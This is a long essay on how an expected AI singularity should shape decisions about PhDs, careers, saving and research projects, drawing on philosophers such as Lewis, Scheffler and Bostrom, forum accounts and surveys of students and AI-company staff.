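A post on the blog Multiplier uses a two-year master's degree in public policy to show how much the belief can matter. A student who enrols in January 2027 misses two years of work but is 40% more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036, when the advantage runs out. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, arrives at the end of 2033 and no work after that counts, the student achieves the same amount either way, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equals seven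 years without the degree.

The author then replaces the single date with a range of dates for the important decisions about AI, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Without the degree, the student's work covers 15 + 45 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. With it, she gets 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. The author then supposes that work before 2029 has three times the leverage, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. The early years now count for 3 × 15 = 45 points, so she gets 90 points without the degree and 63 with it.

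The factor of three comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author says it may be totally wrong. But it could be much too high without changing the conclusion, because skipping the degree is the better choice whenever early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work.

The early years may not be more important for everyone. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize extreme power. A researcher trying to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if she can reduce the risk by 30 to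 50% more than she could on the 2035 one. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. It suggests that donors focus on somewhat later timelines, since a field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. People trying to improve the future in other ways probably have the most leverage if full automation takes more than ten years.

Todd gives similar advice for a different reason. A new graduate might become ten or even a hundred times more useful by spending ten years working her way up in government. It can make sense for her to bet on having that long, even though she may be too late. Someone already established has less to gain from further preparation and can focus on what to do if the singularity comes soon.

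*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes an exercise for choosing what to work on. Readers write down the probability they assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then follow the plan with the highest probability times risk reduction. The post is aimed at newcomers who drop everything for projects that only help if AGI arrives soon, often before they have the skills to contribute.

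The exercise is flawed because it judges each plan only by the date it was made for. Suppose a student thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2042. Her 2042 plan achieves 6 units if AGI comes in 2042 and nothing otherwise, so it scores 1.8. Her 2032 plan achieves 4 units if AGI comes in 2032, so it scores 1.6, and she would choose the 2042 plan under the exercise. But if the 2032 plan would also achieve 3 units in 2042, it is worth 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. She should add up what each plan achieves across all the dates, as the original rule requires. A commenter pointed out that she should also prefer plans that teach her something about her timeline or her abilities, since she can change course later.

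### Whether to begin a PhD

All these considerations apply to students deciding whether to begin a doctorate, which can take six years. Fore (2026) reports in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* that in February Jad Tarifi, a former leader of AI work at Google, warned that young people who start a PhD are "throwing away" years of their lives. Most of the detailed debate concerns students who want to work on AI safety, but much of it applies to other subjects.

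Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), which warns against treating a median forecast as a deadline. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a median of July 2027 for AGI, but its users gave a 7% chance to 2027 and a 41% chance to dates after January 2029, about six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed by the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, a student who spent six years preparing had a 41/91 = 45% chance of starting work before AGI. A PhD was therefore worth the delay if it made her later work a bit more than twice as valuable.

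Lawsen thinks even this calculation is too pessimistic about PhDs. It assumes that work after AGI is worthless and that doctoral students produce nothing, but a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it puts a student on a different path rather than six years ahead on the same one. Because students differ enormously in how well a PhD suits them, and PhDs in the supervision and freedom they offer, Lawsen concludes that personal fit matters much more than the forecast.

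That conclusion holds for the forecasts of 2023 but weakens as timelines shorten. If the chemist's 60% within five years reflects the same chance every year, a student who shares her view has a 33% chance of finishing a six-year PhD before the machines arrive, so the degree has to triple the value of her later work. If she is 90% confident that AGI will arrive within six years, the degree has to multiply that value by ten. A good match between student and supervisor could easily account for a factor of two or three, but rarely for a factor of ten.

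One critic at the time agreed that fit matters but thought shorter timelines should raise the standard of fit a student needs before starting a PhD. Another thought Lawsen had understated the urgency, arguing that the AI safety field was growing so fast that a year of work now might be worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later. (Compounding the commenter's estimate of 10 to 20% a year gives 2.6 to 6.2 times.) Research also has steps people must take in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten. Lawsen replied that later researchers will have a clearer picture of what AGI looks like, and that a PhD replaces a person's least productive years instead of postponing their best ones.

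The two sides also disagree about what a PhD teaches. Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, considers it a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas. The field is short of people who can lead research, and Gleave's impression is that independent research and engineering jobs are usually much worse training for it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world and that students often lack the computing power and model access that important experiments need. The author still accepts that a PhD place may have an advantage over a job, because a safety organisation would probably have hired someone else who cares about safety, while the university might have given the place to someone who doesn't.

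*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a student can leave a PhD if a better opportunity comes up or her timelines shorten, though leaving may upset her supervisor. Lawsen adds that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. But being able to leave only helps if she learns early enough that her timelines were too long. If she learns it because AGI has arrived, it is too late to use those years differently.

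Students near the end of a PhD are in a much easier position. Bessis's *Letter to a PhD student* answers one who was about to finish and asked whether all current research would be "for naught" if AGI came within one to three years. Bessis advises completing the degree and only then deciding whether to stay in academia. He doubts that machines will do all intellectual work soon, but his advice doesn't depend on that. On the chemist's view, assuming the same chance every year, a student with one year left has an 83% chance of finishing before the machines arrive. The student can't recover the years already spent and needs only one more to get the degree. Bessis also says the best way to minimise regret is to do what one truly cares about. Ord would call that a mistake if the aim is to do the most good, but Bessis tells students that selfish reasons are fine at this stage.

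Ord's case for slow projects rests on a longer timeline. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. Then he noticed that he gave transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. With the chemist's credence, the same book would keep 40% of its expected value, so it would still be the right project if it was more than 2.5 times as good as the best quick alternative.

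### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can produce absurd results when the stakes are vast. If human extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, then a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it is worth thousands of lives, and almost any speculative scheme to do so ranks above curing a disease. A critic can say that the argument for dropping other work relies on the same reasoning.

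It doesn't have to, because those who believe the singularity is imminent give it a high probability. The probability that one researcher changes the outcome is small, but it need not be absurdly small. If we take the chemist's 60%, assume a one-in-four chance that the machines would cause a disaster by default, and use the 0.006 percentage points from above for what one extra researcher adds, her chance of averting the disaster is about one in 110,000. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks than that on a single trip. With eight billion people alive, the researcher's chance amounts to about 72,000 lives saved in expectation, not counting future generations.

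The objection still has some force because nobody can measure the 0.006. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, or if her work were as likely to make things worse as better, the expected benefit would shrink or vanish. Even high confidence that a singularity is coming would not resolve either uncertainty.

### Rich or dead

In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman wrote that he expected serious changes from AI within two to five years but mostly ignored this in his personal plans. He saved for retirement, booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, and bought solar panels based on historical returns and utility prices. He said he was preparing his children for the world of the recent past.

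His reason was that most scenarios in which AI becomes extremely capable look either very good or very bad, and his savings won't matter much if everyone ends up rich or dead. His private decisions matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet, so he plans for that case. This applies the expected-value rule correctly, because a future in which both choices lead to the same result contributes nothing to the comparison, however likely it is.

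Kaufman also lists private decisions that the belief does affect. He would rather put up with bad wrists than have treatment that hurts now and helps later, since medicine may soon improve quickly. He suspects his solar panels were a mistake because they tied up money he might want to move.

How much to save should also depend on the probability of a singularity, because savings are useful only in some futures, while money spent now is useful whatever happens later. A simple rule of thumb is to estimate the percentage chance of reaching retirement without transformative AI, and save that percentage of what one would otherwise save.

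That rule cuts too deep. Suppose a person lives for two equal periods, earns an income of 1 in the first and nothing in the second, and gets no interest on savings. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount. If she saves a share s of her income, and savings will matter with probability p, she should choose s to maximise

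ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s).

At her best saving rate, s, saving slightly more would reduce her well-being today by as much as she expects it to add later, so 1/(1 − s) = p/s, which gives s = p/(1 + p). If savings are certain to matter (p = 1), she saves half her income. If the chance is 50% (p = 0.5), she saves a third, so halving the probability reduces her saving by only a third.

This is because the less she saves, the more each remaining coin would be worth to her in old age, so she should be more reluctant to cut the last part of her savings than the first. With p at 40% she should save 57% as much as usual, and at 10% she should save 18% as much. The rule of thumb is more accurate for people who would save only a small share of their income anyway. If retirement lasts a third as long as working life, a p of 50% lowers saving from a quarter of income to a seventh, a fall of 43%.

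The chemist's p can also be higher than the chance that the singularity doesn't come, because savings may still matter if it does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which households receive AI labour according to their wealth, so people don't all end up equally rich, and those with savings have a claim on what the machines produce. If the chemist thinks savings would matter in half of the futures where the singularity comes, her p is 0.4 + 0.3 = 70%, and she should save 82% as much as usual. Kaufman's conclusion that he should keep saving would then hold, though not for the reason he gave.

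### Why research is different

At work, Kaufman does act on his beliefs. He builds systems for detecting pathogens, and he thinks AI will make dangerous ones easier to design, so a comprehensive system is needed quickly. He also plans on AI speeding up the computational side of the work more than the building of partnerships, and making historical data more valuable.

His retirement account has no effect on whether everyone ends up rich or dead, but his research might, so the argument for carrying on does not extend to it. In the chemist's calculation, the 3 units she gains by switching represent her influence over how the singularity turns out. If she has no such influence, the gain is zero, her threshold rises above 100%, and Kaufman's reasoning applies to her research too. She should then keep working on catalysts for the futures where they will be needed. Her belief is a reason to leave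 only if she could do something that matters in the futures where the singularity happens.

A chemist who stays in chemistry still has to consider when the machines might arrive, in a way that Kaufman doesn't when saving for retirement. Suppose she can do either one ten-year project or five two-year projects in a row, and a result counts only if she has it before the machines arrive. Without AI, the long project would have to be worth five times as much as a short one to be the better choice. If her 60% reflects the same chance every year, it has to be worth about twelve times as much, because she has a 69% chance of finishing the first short project and only a 16% chance of finishing the long one. If she instead expects present methods either to succeed within five years or to stall for decades, it has to be worth about six times as much, so the belief hardly affects how long her projects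 should be. If she thinks the chance is the same every year, she should probably break the catalyst work into parts that are useful on their own.

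## Does ordinary work keep its point when the future it was meant for may not come?

If the chemist does the calculation and decides to stay with her catalysts, she may still find it hard to care about them. Researchers mostly work for a future in which somebody will use their results, build on them or at least read them. If she doubts that this future will come, the work may stop making sense to her even if it is still the best thing she can do.

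### Lewis on studying in wartime

The literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1939) took up a similar problem in *Learning in War-Time*, a sermon to Oxford students. The C.S. Lewis Institute (2019) dates it to 22 October 1939, seven weeks after Britain entered the Second World War. Lewis asked why anyone should begin a course of study they would probably not finish, and how they could take an interest in it while their friends' lives and the liberties of Europe were at stake.

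He began with heaven and hell, which he considered far more serious than the war. Christians believe that everyone is on the way to one or the other, so they should already have asked in peacetime how they can spend any time on mathematics or biology. If learning can be justified despite that belief, it can also be justified during a war.

Lewis then argued that the war had only made people notice the situation they were always in. Life has never been secure, and there has always been a plausible reason to put off study until some danger had passed or some injustice had been put right. If people had waited for safety before looking for knowledge and beauty, they would never have started. Instead they work on theorems in besieged cities and make jokes on the scaffold. Lewis admitted that this shows only how people behave, and that they might be wrong to do so.

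Lewis gave two reasons for continuing intellectual work during a war. The first was that giving it up does not make people more purely devoted to the cause. As a soldier in the previous war, he had found that men talked less about the campaign the closer they were to the front line, and he argued that people who stop reading good books read bad ones instead. The second was that no war deserves a person's whole attention. A man may have a duty to risk his life for someone who is drowning, and to learn life-saving if he lives on a dangerous coast. But he would be a monomaniac if he thought of nothing else and wanted all other human activity to stop until everyone could swim. Lewis called rescue a duty "worth dying for, but not worth living for", and he said the same of military service.

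He then argued that these students in particular should study. He said any honest work can be an offering to God, a cleaner's as much as Beethoven's, and that people's talents and circumstances are a fair guide to which work they should do. The students had the ability, and their country had let them stay in Oxford. He added that somebody has to answer bad philosophy, and that people who know the past are less easily fooled by the nonsense of their own time.

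Lewis ended with advice on three things that disturb a scholar in wartime. The first is excitement, which is only a stronger form of peacetime distractions. The second is the feeling that there will not be time to finish. He replied that nobody ever has time to finish, and that the people who work most happily do not take their long-term plans too seriously. The third is fear. He pointed out that war does not make death more common, since everyone dies anyway.

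The opening comparison with hell and the claim that study is an offering to God work only for believers. Lewis also gave a religious reason why a war cannot fill a whole life: a finite thing is unfit to hold the full attention of a human soul. But an atheist can agree that someone who thinks only about lifesaving is a monomaniac, that people have never waited for security, and that those who give up good work tend to fill the time with something worse.

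The secular part of the sermon is a weaker reason for the chemist to carry on than it may seem. Lewis thought taking part in the war was a duty, and he was speaking to people the army had not yet called up. If the chemist could help to prevent a disaster, she is more like a good swimmer on a dangerous coast than like his listeners. By the sermon's reasoning, she should then help, but without giving up everything else in her life.

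Lewis also assumed that other people would carry on the work. He said the significance of what scholars dig up may be clear only to those who come after them. Nobody has time to finish, but that is much easier to accept if someone else can continue. The war threatened the students' own lives, but it did not threaten to leave the world without scholars.

### Scheffler on the need for successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has asked how much of what people value depends on others living after them. He does not believe in personal life after death. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

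In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, a woman learns that she will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He expects that she would lose interest in much of what she now does. His main example is cancer research, which is vulnerable because success may be far off and the value of a cure lies mostly in treating many people over a long time. Both reasons apply to much scientific research, including the chemist's.

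Cancer researchers willingly continue their work even though they already expect to die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler finds this more interesting than the perhaps obvious point that people abandon a goal once they know they cannot reach it. The research would still have a point after the researchers died, but not if everyone else died too.

The asteroid would also kill the woman's family and friends, which is enough to make anyone despair. Scheffler avoids that complication by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, and humanity will end when the last of them dies. James imagines people losing interest in almost everything, even sex. Scheffler does not insist on those details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the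 value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He exempts some things, such as relief from severe pain and, probably, friendship.

The conjecture is about how people would feel, and they could be mistaken. But Scheffler argues that they would believe the work itself had lost value. They would not think that a drug that made them falsely believe humanity had a future would make their work worth doing again. He thinks they would be right about cancer research and is less sure about scholarship. A historian who lost faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

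Scheffler's evidence is a novel and his own sense of how he and people like him would react, and he admits that nobody can check it. He also limits his claims to people who do not expect to survive their own deaths. He allows that a secure sense of purpose may require belief either in one's own survival or in humanity's. Lewis believed he would survive death and, in 1939, had little reason to doubt that humanity would survive, so a secular researcher who fears extinction may not be able to share his calm. Scheffler adds that even people who believe in an afterlife would presumably lose interest in curing cancer if there would soon be no patients.

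### Wolf and later critics

Susan Wolf's reply to Scheffler in *Death and the Afterlife* is mainly about how people ought to react to the prospect of extinction. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that the prospect would be unsettling at first but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a set of reading notes, records two of her reasons. Many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something to their own generation, and comforting other people would still be worthwhile. Wolf does not expect people to be happy, but she thinks their lives could be meaningful.

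Wolf and Scheffler also disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own lifetime. He speculates that a distant end leaves people unmoved because they cannot fit billions of years into their everyday judgements of what matters. Wolf argues instead that if a distant end is no reason to skip homework, neither is an end in eighty years, because there is still plenty of time to do something good.

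The philosopher Agnes Callard, writing during the coronavirus pandemic, points out that there will certainly be a last generation. If its members cannot find meaning without successors, the generation before them can look forward only to a demoralised future, which demoralises them too, and so on back to the present. She concludes that Scheffler "had better be wrong", and she wants scholars in the humanities to start working out what the last people could still care about.

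That chain reaction happens only if each generation's sense of purpose depends entirely on the next one's. Suppose half of it depends on the next generation and half comes from things that need no successors, such as friendship. If a normal sense of purpose counts as 1, the last generation has 0.5. The one before it has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the one before that has 0.875. The last generation loses a lot, though not everything, and generations far from the end lose almost nothing. That would explain why Alvy's worry is funny and the infertile world is not.

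Some activities depend on successors more than others. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Nobody may photograph it or discuss it afterwards, and it will melt by dawn. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value it less, though he grants that reasonable people's intuitions differ. He argues that most people work mainly on projects that serve those already alive, and that the others could switch to equally meaningful ones. On his view, the end of humanity would be worth lamenting but need not make anyone's life worse overall. He is probably too optimistic about researchers, because much of their work is for later people and a scientist can't easily replace a life's project.

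In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston objects to a different step. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to people than their own, because their other concerns depend on it. Johnston replies that everything people care about also depends on the Big Bang, yet nobody thinks it matters more than their family. Scheffler had already answered a similar example about oxygen by saying that people value humanity's survival for its own sake as well. Still, Johnston's point is useful to the chemist, because even though her work may need humanity to survive, it does not follow that protecting humanity is the only work worth doing.

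### Losing successors and losing the need

If the machines kill everyone, Scheffler's argument applies directly, and the researcher's situation is even worse than in his scenarios because she dies too. But she isn't certain this will happen. With a 60% chance that the machines arrive within five years, and the one-in-four chance of disaster assumed earlier, the chance of extinction by then is 15%. If the value of her work depends on people living after her, there is still an 85% chance that they will. The 15% risk is a reason to care somewhat less about the work, but hardly a reason to despair.

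Her feelings may not match the calculated probabilities. Scheffler observes that people know a catastrophe could end human life at any time, yet they take its continuation for granted. A 15% chance within five years may be enough to stop someone from doing so, and the conjecture does not specify how confident a person must be in that continuation for her work to keep its point.

A fatal singularity could also leave intelligent machines behind. In a footnote, Scheffler considers whether people would be consoled if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humans died out. He thinks they might be, somewhat, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival. Machines that had learned from human writing would at least have a close historical connection with us. It is much less clear whether they would be persons,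 or would have any use for the chemist's papers.

If the singularity goes well, humanity continues and Scheffler's condition is met, but the researcher's successors don't need her work. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical use. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of this. In "shallow redundancy", people lose their jobs to machines but can still develop themselves through hobbies and study. In "deep redundancy", even that effort is unnecessary, because tiny robots can exercise people's bodies while they sleep and machines can put knowledge directly into their brains.

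For a cancer researcher, losing everyone who could continue her work and losing the need for it are almost opposites. A fatal singularity leaves nobody to cure, while a good one cures every patient, though her own research may have contributed nothing to it. If she wanted patients to recover, the good outcome gives her that, probably sooner than she hoped, and she loses only her part in bringing it about.

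Lewis would have been suspicious of her regret. He warned that scholars can come to love their own knowing more than the thing known, and to enjoy their talents mainly because the talents are theirs. But wanting to be useful isn't just vanity. Hammerton reports the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces some. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fail this test, and asks why loving and appreciating the good already there should not be enough. A researcher can reasonably be sorry that nobody needed her, but wishing the cure had come later so that she could have found it would be different.

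Most of what Bostrom describes would happen after the machines arrive, so the loss of need affects only the part of the chemist's present work that is meant for that time.

In his review, Johnston suggests another way a future without useful work could affect the present. He argues that if people need humanity to have a future, they must also need that future to be worthwhile. It would not help much if our descendants spent all their time appearing in reality shows. So if nothing people did after a good singularity mattered, those who work for posterity now would lose some of their reason to, as they would if humanity ended.

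Bostrom thinks people would have plenty to live for, and the blogger Scott Alexander goes through his suggestions in *Book Review*. People could admire the truths of a finished science, although Alexander writes, "You will not be asked to help". They could climb Everest on foot even though a machine could put them on the summit, just as climbers today do not take a helicopter. Bostrom calls goals of this kind "artificial purpose". People could also carry out a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, which no machine can do for them.

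Alexander finds some of the ideas gimmicky, such as one person promising to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to someone. He also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could calculate exactly how much each competitor can lift. Research seems harder to preserve than sport. The machines could leave some theorems for people to prove, but a mathematician who wanted to add to what the world can know would know that the machines could have proved them at any time.

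### What different parts of the work depend on

The chemist's job combines several activities that depend on different things.

| Activity | What it needs | If humanity ends | If machines meet every need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A long cumulative project | Other people to continue it and use the result | Loses nearly all its point | People get the result without it |
| Training students for a profession | Years in which they can practise it | Loses most of its point | Loses most of its point |
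| Teaching for understanding | Students who want to understand | Keeps its point for the time left | Keeps its point, unless machines can implant knowledge |
| Curiosity | Someone who wants to know | Keeps its point, if people still have the heart for it | Keeps its point, except for being first |
| Craft | Standards of good work, and often someone to appreciate it | Keeps its point for the time left | Keeps its point as a chosen challenge |

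The long project loses the most value because each stage matters mainly because of the later ones. Some of its value may survive a good singularity if the chemist also sees herself as part of a tradition. Scheffler describes traditions as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond any one lifetime. People could continue experimental chemistry for its own sake, as they do sailing, though nobody would need the catalysts.

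Whether teaching keeps its point depends largely on what the lessons are for. If a student qualifies in three years and the singularity comes in five, her professional training is useful for two. But an hour in which she comes to understand why a reaction stalls is not wasted in either kind of future. Teaching is also a relationship, and Wolf and Scheffler agree that relationships would still matter even in a dying world. In a good singularity, some teaching might become more important. Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is an education that prepares people for leisure through the arts, nature, games and conversation.

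Scheffler and his critics disagree most about curiosity. He suspects that trying to understand quantum mechanics might be less rewarding in a world without a future, because people may think of a good life as one link in a chain of generations. According to the same reading notes that summarise Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, another contributor to the book, thinks that searching for a cure could be worthwhile even if it never benefited anyone. He adds that losing the future might help people concentrate on what is valuable in itself. Frankfurt seems right about the reasons people have, since a puzzle is just as interesting if nobody will remember the answer. Scheffler may still be right about motivation, because frightened people often can't concentrate on puzzles.

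Craft is the closest of these activities to a game. Scheffler calls games "self-contained bubbles of significance", because a hotel in Monopoly matters a lot to the players but not to anyone else. News of humanity's end would not make the hotel any more pointless. But he wonders whether people would still enjoy games in such a world, since part of the pleasure is a rest from things that really matter. A chemist who keeps working only for the satisfaction of a clean synthesis might lose that satisfaction for the same reason. She would probably find the work more satisfying in a good future, especially if she made things for particular people. The Independent's account of Bostrom's book gives the example of a gift made by hand to express a feeling for someone, which a machine-made version could not replace.

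She can act on these differences without leaving chemistry. If she doubts that her catalysts will be needed in the late 2030s, or that anyone will be there to use them, she can spend less time on groundwork for that decade and more on her students and the questions she most wants answered.

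## What do people who hold the belief actually do?

The chemist is hypothetical, and nobody has properly measured what real researchers who share her beliefs do. The evidence consists of a few dozen personal accounts on forums, some surveys of students, the behavior of people who build AI while warning about it, and government bond prices.

### Personal accounts

Most of the accounts come from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two overlapping online communities where short timelines are common. In one thread, about nine people described how shorter timelines had affected them. One parent had left the workplace pension scheme, put off a second child indefinitely, and was spending two-thirds of the time in San Francisco for work while the family lived in Boston. Another compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis, went into counselling, moved into AI work, and began spending more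 freely while still saving for retirement. A third had aimed to save 70% of income and was now happy with 30 to 50%. A fourth had suffered months of worse insomnia but kept the same career, mostly because no alternative seemed very useful.

*How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread from around 2022, drew about twenty answers. One person cut contributions to a retirement account they couldn't access for almost 40 years. Others asked out their crushes, planned a long-postponed trip to Thailand, or decided that a mouth guard against tooth-grinding was no longer worth the discomfort. One was moving from particle physics to AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another would have considered reorganising their life around AI safety if the recent progress had come a year or two sooner, but had already committed to a different,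 all-consuming task. A parent of young daughters, one hoping to be an artist and another a teacher, often wondered whether those careers would make sense in twenty years, but wrote that "I mainly do nothing about it".

In a third thread, Yanni asked mainly for people who had made noteworthy changes to their lives, but at least two of the about seven answers described carrying on much as before. One respondent had dropped everything in 2021 and crossed the Pacific to join Anthropic, yet advised readers to keep saving for retirement in case AI changed less than expected. Another had burned out, quit work and become long-term unemployed. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) drew replies from only three people. One, a university teacher, would carry on as always, however little time was left. Another recommended "99% business as usual" for most people.

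The four threads contain about forty answers, all from people who chose to write. People whose lives have fallen apart or turned around usually have more to tell than people who read a forecast and went back to the lab. The threads therefore show the range of reactions but not how common each one is. Many respondents also gave no probability or date, so it is impossible to compare those with five-year timelines to those with twenty-year timelines.

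The threads are also limited as evidence of whether researchers drop their work. The LessWrong thread asked about personal decisions rather than altruistic career changes, and Yanni said career choices were of little interest, so it's no surprise that most of the changes concern money, health and pleasure. Some people have certainly changed careers, including Luke Muehlhauser, who went on to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the threads can't show what fraction of believers have done so.

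They are more informative about why people stay in their current work. A young doctor in India wrote that he lacked the mathematical skills to help with alignment. He was avoiding specialisms that take more than ten years to train for. He thought a slow transition less likely than not, but he was planning his finances around one because nothing he did would matter in a fast one. Kaufman reasoned the same way about his retirement account. A programmer in the same thread doubted that he would have succeeded in alignment however hard he tried. These people accept that the singularity may be near but think they have nothing better to do about it. Under the rule for switching, they should stay where they are, so their inaction isn't evidence of a gap between belief and action. They may be underestimating themselves, since the field also needs managers, lawyers and writers.

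### Surveys and students

No survey seems to have asked a large sample of researchers both for their timelines and for what they had changed about their saving, career, family plans and studies. If such a survey found that people with short timelines had changed no more than people with long ones, that would be evidence of a gap between belief and action. The large expert panels collect forecasts but not information about how the forecasters live.

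The nearest substitutes concern students and the job market. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports a Lumina Foundation and Gallup poll that asked American college students whether they had thought about changing their field of study because of how AI might affect jobs or industries. Of those enrolled, 14% had thought about it a great deal and 33% a fair amount, while 16% had changed, or roughly one student for every three who had thought seriously about it. The share who had changed was higher among technology students (25%) and vocational students (26%).

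A second survey suggests that most students expect something much milder than a singularity. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, 332 incoming students there and 1,003 students at other American colleges between June and September. Among the Dartmouth undergraduates, 84% thought AI was changing the nature of jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. In its own summary, Dartmouth (2026) wrote that students don't expect a "jobpocalypse". The Dartmouth sample overrepresents women and international students, and students at a highly selective college may have good reason to feel secure.

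Changing major is an odd response to an imminent singularity. Moving from computer science to nursing makes sense if machines will take over programming but hospitals will still be hiring nurses in 2040. If the singularity arrives in five years and makes present plans worthless, the new degree is hardly safer than the old one. The 16% figure is therefore evidence that many students act on what they believe about AI and jobs, but it is almost no evidence about those who expect a far larger change.

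A few students have left university because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells a 2025 Forbes report about Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI would cause human extinction before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, so she acted on the argument for dropping other work. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted in the same report, gave a more ordinary reason for leaving. He said that if machines will automate a career by the end of the decade, each year in college shortens that career by a year.

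Others hesitate, such as the computer science student who wrote *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* (Kuperman, 2025). He was due to graduate in 2028, cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of AGI before then, and was seriously considering dropping out or changing major. The first person to reply strongly discouraged almost anyone from leaving without an excellent alternative, and suspected degrees would become more useful as signals of ability once AI made it harder to judge applicants by work tests.

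Nobody seems to have counted the students who left because they expected AGI. Enrolment figures rule out a mass departure from college, but they are too large to reveal a few hundred people like Blair. Loizos (2026), in *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*, reports that computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 6% in a year, after a 3% fall the year before, while college enrolment nationally rose by 2%. San Diego, the only campus where computer science enrolment did not fall, had just added a degree in AI. Students are avoiding a subject whose graduates struggle to find work, but they are still going to college.

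### Building what one warns against

People at AI companies have good information about how fast the technology is moving, and many of them say publicly that people may soon lose control of it. In July 2026, employees of several companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list saved the day the letter was published has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

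The letter is better evidence of what the signatories believe than of what they are willing to give up. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so signing hardly meant defying an employer. Some employees may still have thought it risky, since 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The share was much higher among the best-known researchers. The other 96% of staff at the three companies may have disagreed with the letter or not got round to signing it.

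Mowshowitz also collects comments from signatories, whose situations differ. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind writes that he dedicated his career to AI safety because advanced AI could go very well or very badly, so there is no obvious gap between his belief and his work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI is evidently uneasy about the progress he is paid to produce. He writes that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

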